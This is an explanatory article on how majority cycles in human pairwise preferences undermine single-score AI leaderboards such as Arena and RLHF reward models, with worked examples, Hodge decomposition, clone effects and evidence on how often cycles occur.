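# Choosing among AI policies when human pairwise preferences form cycles

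## How comparisons of AI outputs can form a cycle

AI developers often learn which outputs people prefer by showing them two and asking them to choose. The majority preferences can form a cycle, in which most people prefer output A to output B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and they have long been a standard topic in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. They matter for AI because leaderboards and chatbot training both turn pairwise choices into one score per option, and scores put the options in order, so they cannot represent a cycle.

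The options can be whole AI systems or single responses. In machine learning, a policy is an AI system seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Choosing a policy can therefore mean choosing among finished models or choosing how one model should respond.

### From votes to scores

The best-known comparison site, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie, after which the site reveals the names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked for comparisons instead of grades because a crowd of strangers is unlikely to share a grading standard. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, every major AI laboratory now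 uses the site's leaderboard.

The votes first yield a table of win rates. A win rate is the share of comparisons that A wins against B, and the margin is that share minus B's share, so a 60% win rate is a margin of 0.2. To get from the table to a ranking, Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a single score s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

The log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a win rate p, equal the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean a win rate of 50%, a gap of 0.405 means 60%, and a gap of 1 means 73%. Because gaps add up, the model also predicts win rates for pairs that nobody has compared. If A wins 60% against B and B wins 55% against C, the model implies that A leads C by 0.405 + 0.201 = 0.606, a win rate of about 65%.

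Arena's published scores resemble chess ratings because the site multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and adds 1,000, a change that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes as "purely cosmetic". The site began with true Elo ratings, the chess system, which updates a Bradley-Terry kind of score after every game. A player with a predicted 75% chance of winning gains a quarter of a fixed step for a win and drops three quarters of it for a loss. Recent games therefore count more, which suits players who improve. LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site switched to one Bradley-Terry fit over all votes because most models stay the same from one vote to the next, so the order of the games should not matter. The site counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

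Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, applies the same formula to single responses. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response a number, so that differences between the numbers predict the annotators' choices. Finally, they train the policy to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The procedure assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around a shared truth. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) singles out this assumption for criticism.

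### Condorcet's example

Three voters are enough to produce a cycle.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 put A above B, voters 1 and 2 put B above C, and voters 2 and 3 put C above A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) restates the example for a language model's responses, with a third of the population holding each ranking.

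A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, is a loop of options in which a majority prefers each option to the next. Loops can be long, but Liu and colleagues prove that any set of options with a cycle also contains a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough to detect whether a cycle exists. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority comparison. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other, and Condorcet's example has none.

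Real votes rarely split so evenly. Suppose three models have this record:

| Comparison | Win rate | Margin | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 0.2 | 0.405 |
| B against C | 55% | 0.1 | 0.201 |
| C against A | 70% | 0.4 | 0.847 |

Each model beats one rival and loses to the other, so again there is no Condorcet winner. The Bradley-Terry model predicts from A's results against B and B's results against C that A would beat C about 65% of the time, but A wins only 30%.

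### Where a cycle comes from

Disagreement between people can be enough to produce a cycle. Suppose that, of 100 people ranking three models from best to worst, 30 answer ABC, 25 answer BCA, 30 answer CAB and 15 answer CBA. Then 60 people prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C, and 70 prefer C to A. Nobody has made a mistake, and asking the same people again would produce the same majorities.

Pooling over prompts can also produce a cycle, even with a single judge. Suppose a judge compares models A, B and C on 30 prompts and ranks them, from best to worst, ABC on ten coding problems, BCA on ten requests for a summary and CAB on ten requests for a poem. Over all 30 prompts, A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times and C beats A 20 times. There is no cycle within any one task, and a user who knows the task can pick the best model for it. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober,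 2011) gives a similar example, in which a professor always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. Over a term, the professor's choices form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, although distances cannot be cyclic.

A comparison between models nearly always pools over prompts, and even a comparison between responses to one prompt can pool over criteria. For a classroom experiment on health choices, *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes options by their risk of immediate death, extra years of life and days of migraine. The experimenters set the values so that anyone who picks whichever option is better on more of these attributes will form a cycle. An annotator who compares responses on accuracy, brevity and tone could form a cycle in the same way. Language models acting as judges may have a similar problem, since *Multiple latent orderings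 better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's apparently incoherent choices can come from averaging over several coherent orderings.

With the health options, one person's choices form a cycle, even though each attribute alone ranks the options consistently. This is individual intransitivity, in which one person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and psychologists have argued about it for decades. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered 18 students five lotteries in which each larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Eight of them mostly chose the larger prize between neighbouring lotteries, whose chances were nearly equal, but chose the better chance of winning between the two lotteries at the ends of the series. An annotator might do the same with a series of answers, each a little more detailed and a little less accurate than the one before.

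Researchers still dispute how many of those students were truly intransitive. Tversky retested the eight and counted five, while a corrected test in 1985 found only one. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined his data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that shifting between consistent rankings could explain most of the apparent cycles. But *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bayesian analyses of several replications found strong evidence against that explanation for about a quarter of participants. Tversky designed his lotteries to provoke the effect, however, so that figure is a poor guide to how often annotators' preferences among chatbot answers form cycles.

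Sampling noise can produce a cycle even when nobody's preferences are unusual. Suppose three models are equally good and each pair receives an odd number of independent votes. Chance alone then decides which model wins each pair. The three majorities have eight equally likely combinations, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will show a cycle that reflects only noise.

Even with a large vote total, the result for each pair can be uncertain, because the votes are spread over many pairs. Arena lists a model once its rating has settled, after at least 1,000 votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If 1,000 votes are divided evenly among 50 opponents, each pair gets 20. With 20 votes, a model that truly wins 55% of the time will be behind in the count about one time in four. The usual 95% interval around a 55% result excludes an even split only after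 nearly 400 votes on that pair. Overall scores are steadier because they draw on all of a model's votes, but they can also leave the order uncertain. In the first week of September 2026, the top two models on Arena's overall list scored 1507 ± 5 and 1505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Win rates give limited evidence about the source of a cycle. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The three win rates therefore cannot add up to more than 200% if every vote comes from some consistent ranking and the same mix of people and prompts is used for all three pairs. This is one form of what Regenwetter and colleagues call the triangle inequality. Condorcet's example adds up to exactly 200%, and the record of 60%, 55% and 70% adds up to 185%, so both satisfy the inequality. A total clearly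 above 200% would mean that disagreement, pooling over prompts and noise could not explain the cycle by themselves.

Below that line, we can infer very little from the table about the users whose preferences produced it. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations with identical win rates for every pair of six models. In one, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In the other, opinions are scattered, but every user's favourite is a, b or c. A leaderboard that recommends a, b and c serves the scattered population well, but it gives 40% of the divided population only their three lowest-ranked models.

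Researchers therefore can't tell these sources apart from the vote totals alone. Collecting more votes on the same pairs will show whether the cycle is noise, and splitting the votes by type of prompt will show whether it comes from pooling. To detect individual intransitivity, researchers need the same person to judge all three pairs, preferably more than once. Arena's early data could hardly meet that need, since 90,000 people cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average, spread over more than 50 models.

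### Three questions about one table

Once the win rates are reliable, one can ask three questions about them: whether they contain any majority cycle, whether a cycle at the top leaves no Condorcet winner, and whether a set of scores can reproduce them exactly. The literature does not always distinguish these questions. Liu and colleagues, for instance, count a reward model as capturing people's preferences if it gives the higher number to the majority's choice in every pair. They prove that, barring ties, such a reward model exists if and only if there is no majority cycle, regardless of the sizes of the majorities.

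A cycle among some options does not rule out a best one. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, here labelled A to D. A beats B with 51%, B beats C with 51% and C beats A with 54%, but D beats A, B and C with 53%, 52% and 51%. No full ranking is consistent with every majority, but D is a Condorcet winner, so a developer who needs only one response can choose it without overruling any majority. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every option then loses to another, so one can start anywhere and keep moving to an option that beats the current one. With finitely many options, this eventually leads back to an option already visited, which completes a cycle.

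An exact fit is a much stricter requirement. Xing (2026) shows in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a table of win rates exactly if and only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero. For the record of 60%, 55% and 70%, the sum is 0.405 + 0.201 + 0.847 = 1.453. Any majority cycle fails this test, because every win rate around it is above 50% and so has positive log-odds.

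Bradley-Terry scores can also fail to fit a table that has no majority cycle. In one of Xing's examples, at a moderate setting, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. A is a Condorcet winner, and the ranking ABC agrees with every majority. But the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of zero. Scores that matched the results for A against B and B against C would predict that A beats C 92% of the time. Xing's explanation is that judges notice some differences more easily than others, and C's faults are easier to see next to B than next to A. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce is called the cyclic component, and it can be large even when the majorities form no cycle. In real votes the sum will almost never be exactly zero, even if the Bradley-Terry model is true, so the practical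 test is whether it differs from zero by more than sampling noise would explain.

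## What a single score does to cyclic comparisons

A leaderboard or a reward model must assign scores even when no set of scores can reproduce the win rates. In that case, the usual fitting methods return the scores that fit the data best, without indicating the mismatch. Those scores can depend on how often each pair was compared and which other models were included.

### Why every loop must add up to zero

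To prove the loop test from the previous section, suppose first that some scores reproduce the table exactly. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A are then s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A). Each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the log-odds sum to zero. The same cancellation happens in longer loops.

If the log-odds around every loop instead sum to zero, a single score for each option can fit the comparisons exactly. We can give A a score of zero, and give every other option the sum of the log-odds along any chain of comparisons from it to A. Two chains from the same option must give the same score, because otherwise going out along one and back along the other would make a loop with a nonzero sum. The differences between these scores match the log-odds of every pair. Xing proves this for any set of comparisons that connects all the options.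 Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that checking loops of three is enough if the table covers every pair.

The condition is strict because a small set of score gaps determines every predicted win rate. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, but 49 gaps are enough to fix the predictions for all of them.

### Splitting a table into scores and a remainder

When the loops do not add up to zero, one can still ask how much of the table scores explain. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, answered this with a tool from geometry, the Hodge decomposition. Write l(i,j) for the log-odds that i beats j, and w(i,j) for the share of all comparisons that pit i against j. The method chooses the scores that minimise

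Σ w(i,j) · [l(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))]²,

where the sum runs over all pairs that met. The fitted differences s(i) − s(j) form the score part of the table, and whatever remains is the cyclic component. For each option, the weighted remainders add up to zero: if it does better than its score predicts against some rivals, it does worse against others. The weighted squares of the two parts add up to the weighted squares of the original log-odds, so one can say what percentage of the table is cyclic. Jiang and colleagues call this a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

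If every pair is compared equally often, an option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, counting its log-odds against itself as zero. In the running example, the scores are 0.216 for C, −0.068 for B and −0.147 for A.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic component | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.405 | −0.079 | 0.484 | 60% | 48% |
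| B against C | 0.201 | −0.284 | 0.484 | 55% | 43% |
| C against A | 0.847 | 0.363 | 0.484 | 70% | 59% |

The fit ranks the models C, B, A, which contradicts two of the three majorities. It predicts that C beats B 57% of the time, but B actually wins 55% of the time. It also predicts that B beats A 52% of the time, but A wins 60%. The ranking C, A, B would contradict only the narrowest majority, B's 55% over C.

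*Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (Luo and Liu, 2026) gives the cyclic share for a loop of three as the square of the loop sum divided by three times the sum of the squared log-odds. Here that is 1.453² / (3 × 0.923), or about 76%, so scores account for less than a quarter of the table.

Leaderboards usually fit the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Xing shows that this fit is nearly the same as the least-squares fit when win rates are close to 50%. In the running example, the maximum-likelihood fit also ranks C, B, A and predicts that C beats B 57% of the time. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, each model's predicted total of wins under the fitted scores equals its actual total. If every pair meets equally often, the ranking therefore follows the average win rates, which are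 57.5% for C, 47.5% for B and 45% for A. The fit can contradict so many majorities because it depends on each model's average result, regardless of how many rivals the model beats.

### How the choice of pairings changes the ranking

Leaving out one pair of the running example at a time shows how an average depends on which pairs it includes.

| Pair left out | Fitted ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual result |
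|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A wins 65% | A wins 30% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B wins 74% | B wins 40% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C wins 78% | C wins 45% |

When one pair is missing from the data, any of the three models can come first, depending on which pair it is, even though no win rate has changed. The two remaining comparisons can't form a cycle, so the scores fit them perfectly and the data show no sign of a problem.

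Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove a general version of this result. They define a final Elo rating as a set of scores that the next game is not expected to change. If the pairings connect all the players and their frequencies are fixed, exactly one such set exists, apart from a constant added to every score. But if the log-odds fail the loop test, at least two choices of frequencies lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules without loops, like those in the table. If two chains of games between the same players have different log-odds totals, a schedule built around one chain will give different ratings from one built around the other.

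The ranking can also change when users still compare every pair. In a loop of three, the least-squares fit divides the loop sum among the pairs in inverse proportion to their votes, so the pair with the fewest votes has the largest error. If 10% of the votes compare A with C and each of the other two pairs receives 45%, A ranks first. If 70% compare B with C and each of the other pairs receives 15%, B ranks first. A site that seeks more votes on close matches or new models could therefore change the ranking even if users' preferences stay the same.

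Such sites often use the current scores to choose the next pairing. Hamilton and colleagues link their result to earlier work showing that Elo ratings may never settle when matchmaking adapts this way.

### A wrong ranking without any majority cycle

A single-score fit can fail to rank the best option first even when the majorities are consistent. In Xing's example from the previous section, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. More generally, the log-odds are e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C, where e is a small positive number. With C's score set to zero, the least-squares fit gives A a score of 8e/3 and B a score of 10e/3. B ranks first, although A beats both other options, because B's lopsided win over C raises its average and A has no comparable win. About 31% of the squared log-odds is cyclic. At the win rates above, the maximum-likelihood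 fit predicts that B beats A 53% of the time.

Xing's explanation, as mentioned earlier, is that judges notice some differences more easily than others. In this theory of unequal attention, the log-odds of a choice equal

default + attention × (value of the first answer − value of the second answer).

An answer's value is what the judge would assign it after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier, which cannot be negative, reflects how easily the judge notices the difference between the two answers being compared. The default covers tendencies unrelated to that difference, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. The example follows if A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, the defaults are zero, and the multipliers are e for A and B, e/2 for A and C, and 5e for B and C.

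If the multiplier were the same for every pair, the log-odds would be rescaled values and the Bradley-Terry model would be right. Unequal multipliers can create a cyclic component, but they cannot make a majority prefer the worse answer, since that would take a negative multiplier. Unequal attention therefore cannot produce a majority cycle without defaults.

The loop test cannot detect some of judges' default preferences. Suppose judges give a fixed bonus to every answer in a familiar format. The bonus raises an answer's score by the same amount in every comparison, so the score differences around every loop still add up to zero. An exact fit shows that a score can summarise the choices, but the score may partly measure formatting.

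Votes alone cannot confirm or refute this account. Any values and multipliers can reproduce any table of win rates if the default for each pair can be set to whatever is left over. Without defaults, the values must be in the right order, but any values in that order still fit. Xing's table fits values of 2, 1 and 0, but it also fits values of 10, 1 and 0 with multipliers of e/9, e/10 and 5e. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people noticed. Collecting more votes makes the win rate more precise but does not show which explanation is right.

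Response times might show how much better one option is than another. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried almost no information about how large the difference was (0.0001 bits per judgement), but the response times carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms could easily record such times. However, the bar task has a known correct answer, and the experiment does not show that response times would be as informative when people compare two chatbot answers.

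### Giving each model two numbers

Elo can misrank players even when their results contain no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, study games in which player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with the same probability g, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability d. Both probabilities are above one half, so the ranking 1, 2, 3 puts the likelier winner of each pair first. But Elo puts player 2 first when g is close to one half and d is close to one. If every pair plays equally often, Elo ranks players by their average win rates, so player 2 comes first whenever d is greater than 3g − 1. For example, if player 1 wins 60% of its games, Elo ranks player 2 first when player 2 beats player 3 more than 80% of the time.

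Bertrand and colleagues propose a "disc" model that gives each player two numbers, u and v, and sets the log-odds that i beats j to

u(i)·v(j) − v(i)·u(j).

When every v is positive, this is the same as

v(i)·v(j)·[u(i)/v(i) − u(j)/v(j)].

The ratio u/v then acts as the player's strength, and v measures its consistency. A more consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Xing's table at e = 0.4 fits exactly if A, B and C have strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.2, 2 and 1. A is the strongest but wins narrowly because its consistency is low.

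The same formula can describe a cycle. Each player is a point with coordinates u and v, and the smallest convex shape containing all the points shows whether the players can be ranked. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if the origin lies outside this shape, a ranking agrees with every result, and if it lies inside, some loop passes through all the players. This leaves aside the borderline case where the origin lies on the edge. The running example is the second case, since placing A at (1, 0), B at (0, 0.405) and C at (−0.495, −0.847) reproduces all three win rates, and the origin lies inside the triangle.

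One disc can reproduce any table for three players, but larger tables may need a sum of several discs. In tests on a wide range of games, Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries and predicted them from the rest. The disc model predicted the hidden win rates better than Elo on average, with the largest gains in games that experts consider cyclic. But when a disc is cyclic, the two numbers it assigns each player do not give a ranking, so anyone who needs one must still decide how to break the cycle.

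### How near-copies reorder the other models

Scores also depend on which models are in the pool. A clone is a near-copy of a model that performs like the original against every other model. Developers can easily produce clones by releasing several versions of one system.

Suppose that two clones of B join the running example, that clones split votes evenly with each other and with the original, and that every pair meets equally often. A now beats three of its four opponents 60% of the time, so its average rises from 45% to 52.5%. C's average falls from 57.5% to 51.3% because it loses narrowly to B and both clones. The ranking changes from C, B, A to A, C, B, even though A's win rate against each model is unchanged. Adding five clones of C to the original three models would instead put B first.

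Cloning B affects the scores in the same way as uneven pairings, because each clone makes the other models meet a B-like opponent more often. If the loops added up to zero, the clones would not change the score gaps between the original models. The effect does not require a majority cycle. In Xing's example, adding a single clone of B puts A back in first place, with an average win rate of 59.9%, while B's is 59.4%.

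In these examples, adding copies of a model does not raise that model's own score. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a model's rating rises when the pool gains copies of an opponent it beats. In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three have the same score. After one copy of C joins, B's average log-odds rise to 1.15 and A's fall to −1.15. Using these averages as scores gives B about a 91% chance of beating A, but B actually wins only about 1% of the time.

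Clones can also distort predictions without changing the ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents, where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time, because the many close games against the copies outweigh the lopsided result between A and C.

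Clones can also distort rankings from methods other than Elo. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight clones to a simulated group of eight agents and compared how well several algorithms ranked the original eight. Errors generally increased, particularly for the top three places. Near-duplicate prompts can also skew a comparison by giving one kind of task extra weight. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore argues that protection against cloned models alone is insufficient for a site where anyone can submit prompts. Some voting rules do protect against cloned models, as a later section explains.

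### When a single score is still a good summary

The best argument for scores is that they predict well. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. Yet Elo's single scores often predicted each result from earlier results as well as more flexible methods did, or better. On the Arena votes, Elo's average prediction error was 0.6607, compared with 0.6611 for a method that gives each model several numbers and 0.6619 for one that uses each pair's past win rate. Guessing 50% every time would give 0.693.

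Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's success mainly to sparse data. A more flexible method has more numbers to estimate, so it can fit noise when each player has few games. In Hearthstone, a card game with many games among only 27 players in their data, the more flexible methods had lower errors (0.6847 and 0.6853) than Elo (0.6898). But Arena and Hearthstone both average about 180 games per pair, so the amount of data alone does not explain the difference. Part of the reason is probably that Arena votes are less cyclic, since Xing found a cyclic share of only 4.2% in a sample of them.

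Good predictions do not guarantee a good ranking, however. Xing shows that the information lost by using scores is roughly proportional to the square of the cyclic component, so a small component hardly affects predictions. Even in the running example, where the component is large, the loss is only about 0.04 bits per vote. But a small component can still make the ranking contradict the majority. This happens whenever the cyclic component for a pair of models favours the lower-ranked one and exceeds the gap between their scores, so a tiny component can be enough when the scores are nearly equal.

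Errors should therefore concentrate among models with similar scores. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with food. A group of people may have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but still clearly prefer the second set of foods to the first. Likewise, a leaderboard can reliably show which models belong near the top without reliably showing which of them is best. Readers choosing between the top two should look at their direct comparison.

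A small cyclic share is also weak evidence when there are few models. Luo and Liu point out that a ranking can always be fitted, even if coin flips decided the winners. As the previous section showed, random results among three models avoid a cycle three times out of four. When they do, and the margins are equal, scores explain 89% of the squared margins. The share is informative only when compared with what chance would produce for the same pairings.

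Fixing the pool of models and the frequency of each pairing removes much of the arbitrariness. The result of Hamilton and colleagues then guarantees a unique set of final ratings, so two evaluators with enough votes from the same population would reach the same ranking. If all pairings are equally frequent, the ranking also orders the models by their average win rate against the pool. That is useful for judging how a model performs against typical competitors, provided that the pool is a reasonable sample of them.

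Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) explain in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that balanced pairings guarantee that the fit recovers the score part of the table for numerical ratings, but not for wins and losses, because the Bradley-Terry model fits probabilities instead of log-odds. Suppose that every pair is compared equally often, and that B beats A 58% of the time and C 90% of the time, while A beats C 99% of the time. The maximum-likelihood fit ranks B first, since B's average win rate is 74% and A's is 70.5%. The least-squares fit ranks A first, because the difference between 90% and 99% is much larger in log-odds.

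## How often groups of people produce cycles when they rank options

The more often people's preferences form cycles, the more the faults of a single score matter in practice. Theoretical estimates range from a few per cent to near certainty, depending on the number of options and how much people are assumed to agree. Surveys of voters show almost no cycles, while small panels ranking AI-made images produce them fairly often.

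### Rankings drawn at random

Most theoretical estimates start from impartial culture, the assumption that every voter draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three options have six possible rankings, so three voters can produce 6³ = 216 combinations. A cycle occurs only if the voters hold the three rankings in Condorcet's example, one each, or the three reverse rankings. There are six ways to assign each set to the three voters, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce cycles, or 5.6%. With five voters, 540 of the 7,776 combinations do, or 6.9%.

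As the number of voters grows, the chance levels off at 8.8%. It stays below the 25% that independent votes on each pair would give, because no ranking can agree with all three of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", or with none of them. A voter who agrees with one of these statements is therefore less likely to agree with the next. Liu and colleagues calculate the covariances, which amount to a correlation of −1/3 between any two of the answers. In a large electorate, the three vote totals are approximately normal with the same correlation, so the chance of a cycle is

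1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

Adding options makes it less likely that any of them beats all the others.

| Voters | No Condorcet winner, three options | No Condorcet winner, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 17.5% |

Under impartial culture with an odd number of voters, the chance that no option beats all the others is exactly twice as high for four options as for three. Four options contain four triples, so the expected number of cyclic triples is four times the three-option chance. If exactly one triple is cyclic, the fourth option either beats all three of its members or loses to all three. These cases are equally likely, so there is no winner half the time. Otherwise, if there is a cycle, exactly two triples are cyclic and there is no winner. The chance of no winner is therefore half the expected number of cyclic triples,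 or twice the three-option chance.

With seven options, a Condorcet winner exists at least 63% of the time, according to a result of Peter Fishburn's cited in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). An even number of voters makes a winner less likely, because ties become possible. In the three-candidate calculations of *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025), the probability of a winner is close to its large-electorate value even for small odd electorates, but for small even electorates it is well below that value and rises slowly as the number of voters grows.

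Under impartial culture, cycles in large electorates always occur among near-ties. With 10,000 voters, about 95% of win rates fall between 49% and 51%. Adding voters does not remove the cycles, because the margins shrink as fast as the sampling noise. Cycles are even more common when all three contests are especially close. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) proves that the chance of a cycle then rises to its worst possible value, which for three options is 25%, the same as if independent coin flips decided the contests.

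Other assumptions give different figures. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) assumes that every division of a large population among the six rankings is equally likely, rather than that each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six. It derives a chance of exactly 1/16, or 6.25%, that three options form a cycle. Liu and colleagues get about the same figure by simulation. Sauermann (2022) shows in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* that some assumptions make cycles much more likely than impartial culture does. For instance, if each voter draws only from the three rankings in Condorcet's example, a large electorate is almost certain to form a cycle.

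Cycles are usually less common in simulations where voters have something in common. One common method places voters and options at points in a space and assumes that each voter prefers the closer option. In simulations with 15 voters by Brandt and Seedig, also cited in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, there was a Condorcet winner 98% of the time with three options, but only 59% with 50.

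### Why many responses almost guarantee a cycle

A language model can produce any number of responses to a prompt, so the effect of adding options is especially relevant to AI. Liu and colleagues prove that under impartial culture, with at least three annotators and n responses, the chance of at least one majority cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance therefore approaches one exponentially fast as responses are added.

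The proof divides the n responses into n/3 triples that have no responses in common, and uses only these triples. We can generate a random ranking by giving each response an independent random score and sorting the responses by score. Each triple depends on different scores, so whether one forms a cycle is independent of whether the others do. With three annotators, each triple avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, so all n/3 triples avoid one with probability (17/18)^(n/3).

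By this argument, the chance of a cycle is at least 44% for 30 responses and at least 90% for 123. With very many annotators, the 8.8% figure above raises the lower bound for 30 responses to 60%. The true chances are higher, because 30 responses contain 4,060 triples and the argument uses only ten of them.

A cycle can lie below a Condorcet winner, so it doesn't always leave the best response in doubt. The triples argument doesn't show whether a cycle is among the best responses or among mediocre ones that nobody would choose.

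Liu and colleagues also show that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. Under impartial culture with three annotators, the chance of a winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and with more annotators the rate approaches 1/n. This result concerns the top of the ranking, but it doesn't account for cases where nearly everyone likes the same response best.

Liu and colleagues extend both results to the Luce model, which allows responses to differ in quality. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. If all weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, a cycle still becomes almost certain and a Condorcet winner still becomes rare.

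However, these cycles come from using small panels. In the Luce model, an annotator ranks response i above response j with probability

weight(i) / (weight(i) + weight(j)),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithms of the weights as scores. If researchers could ask the whole population, scores would fit the win rates exactly and there would be no majority cycle. The theorem instead fixes the number of annotators and lets the number of responses grow, until some small panel majority goes against the population's preference.

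Suppose that one response has a weight of 10 and 100 others each have a weight of 1. About 91% of people prefer the first response to any given rival. A panel of three will still side with a given rival 2.3% of the time, so on average two or three of the 100 rivals will beat the first response. With a panel of 101, a rival would practically never win. A developer who found a cycle in this case would need more annotators rather than a different theory of what people want.

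### Almost no cycles in 253 elections

Elections provide the largest test of whether real preferences resemble random rankings. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) analysed surveys taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. The 424,413 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella converted each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference, and found the majority preference for every pair. Because they used ratings instead of ballots, tactical voting should have had little effect.

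Of the parliamentary and presidential elections, only Peru's 2011 presidential election lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. The surveys also contained four cycles among parties or candidates ranked below a Condorcet winner. In total, five of the 8,099 triples of parties or candidates were cyclic, or 0.06%. The impartial culture model predicts about 700.

Barbaro and Kurella used a bootstrap to check whether sampling error had hidden cycles. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples of the same size from the original respondents, with replacement, and repeated the count. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle that prevented a winner. Among parliamentary elections, such cycles were most common in Peru in 2011 and Iceland in 2003, occurring in about 18% and 11% of samples.

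The Peruvian presidential cycle was fragile as well, since 73.9% of the new samples gave a consistent order. It disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the survey to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. None of the 10,000 weighted samples contained a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them. For Croatia in 2007, however, weighting raised the share of samples with a cycle to 11.4%.

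The method could not detect individual intransitivity, because ratings always give each person a consistent ranking. Respondents left some parties unrated, and the main analysis ranks those last. Replacing the missing ratings with the median did not substantially change the number of cycles. Adding random noise of up to a tenth of the scale to every rating, which breaks nearly all ties, produced cycles in more than 5% of runs for only four elections.

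A 2011 review of 37 empirical studies, quoted in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, also concluded that the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle, "probably is not a widespread phenomenon". Barbaro and Kurella, however, consider a cycle likely in two national elections studied by others, Denmark's in 1994 and the United States' in 2016.

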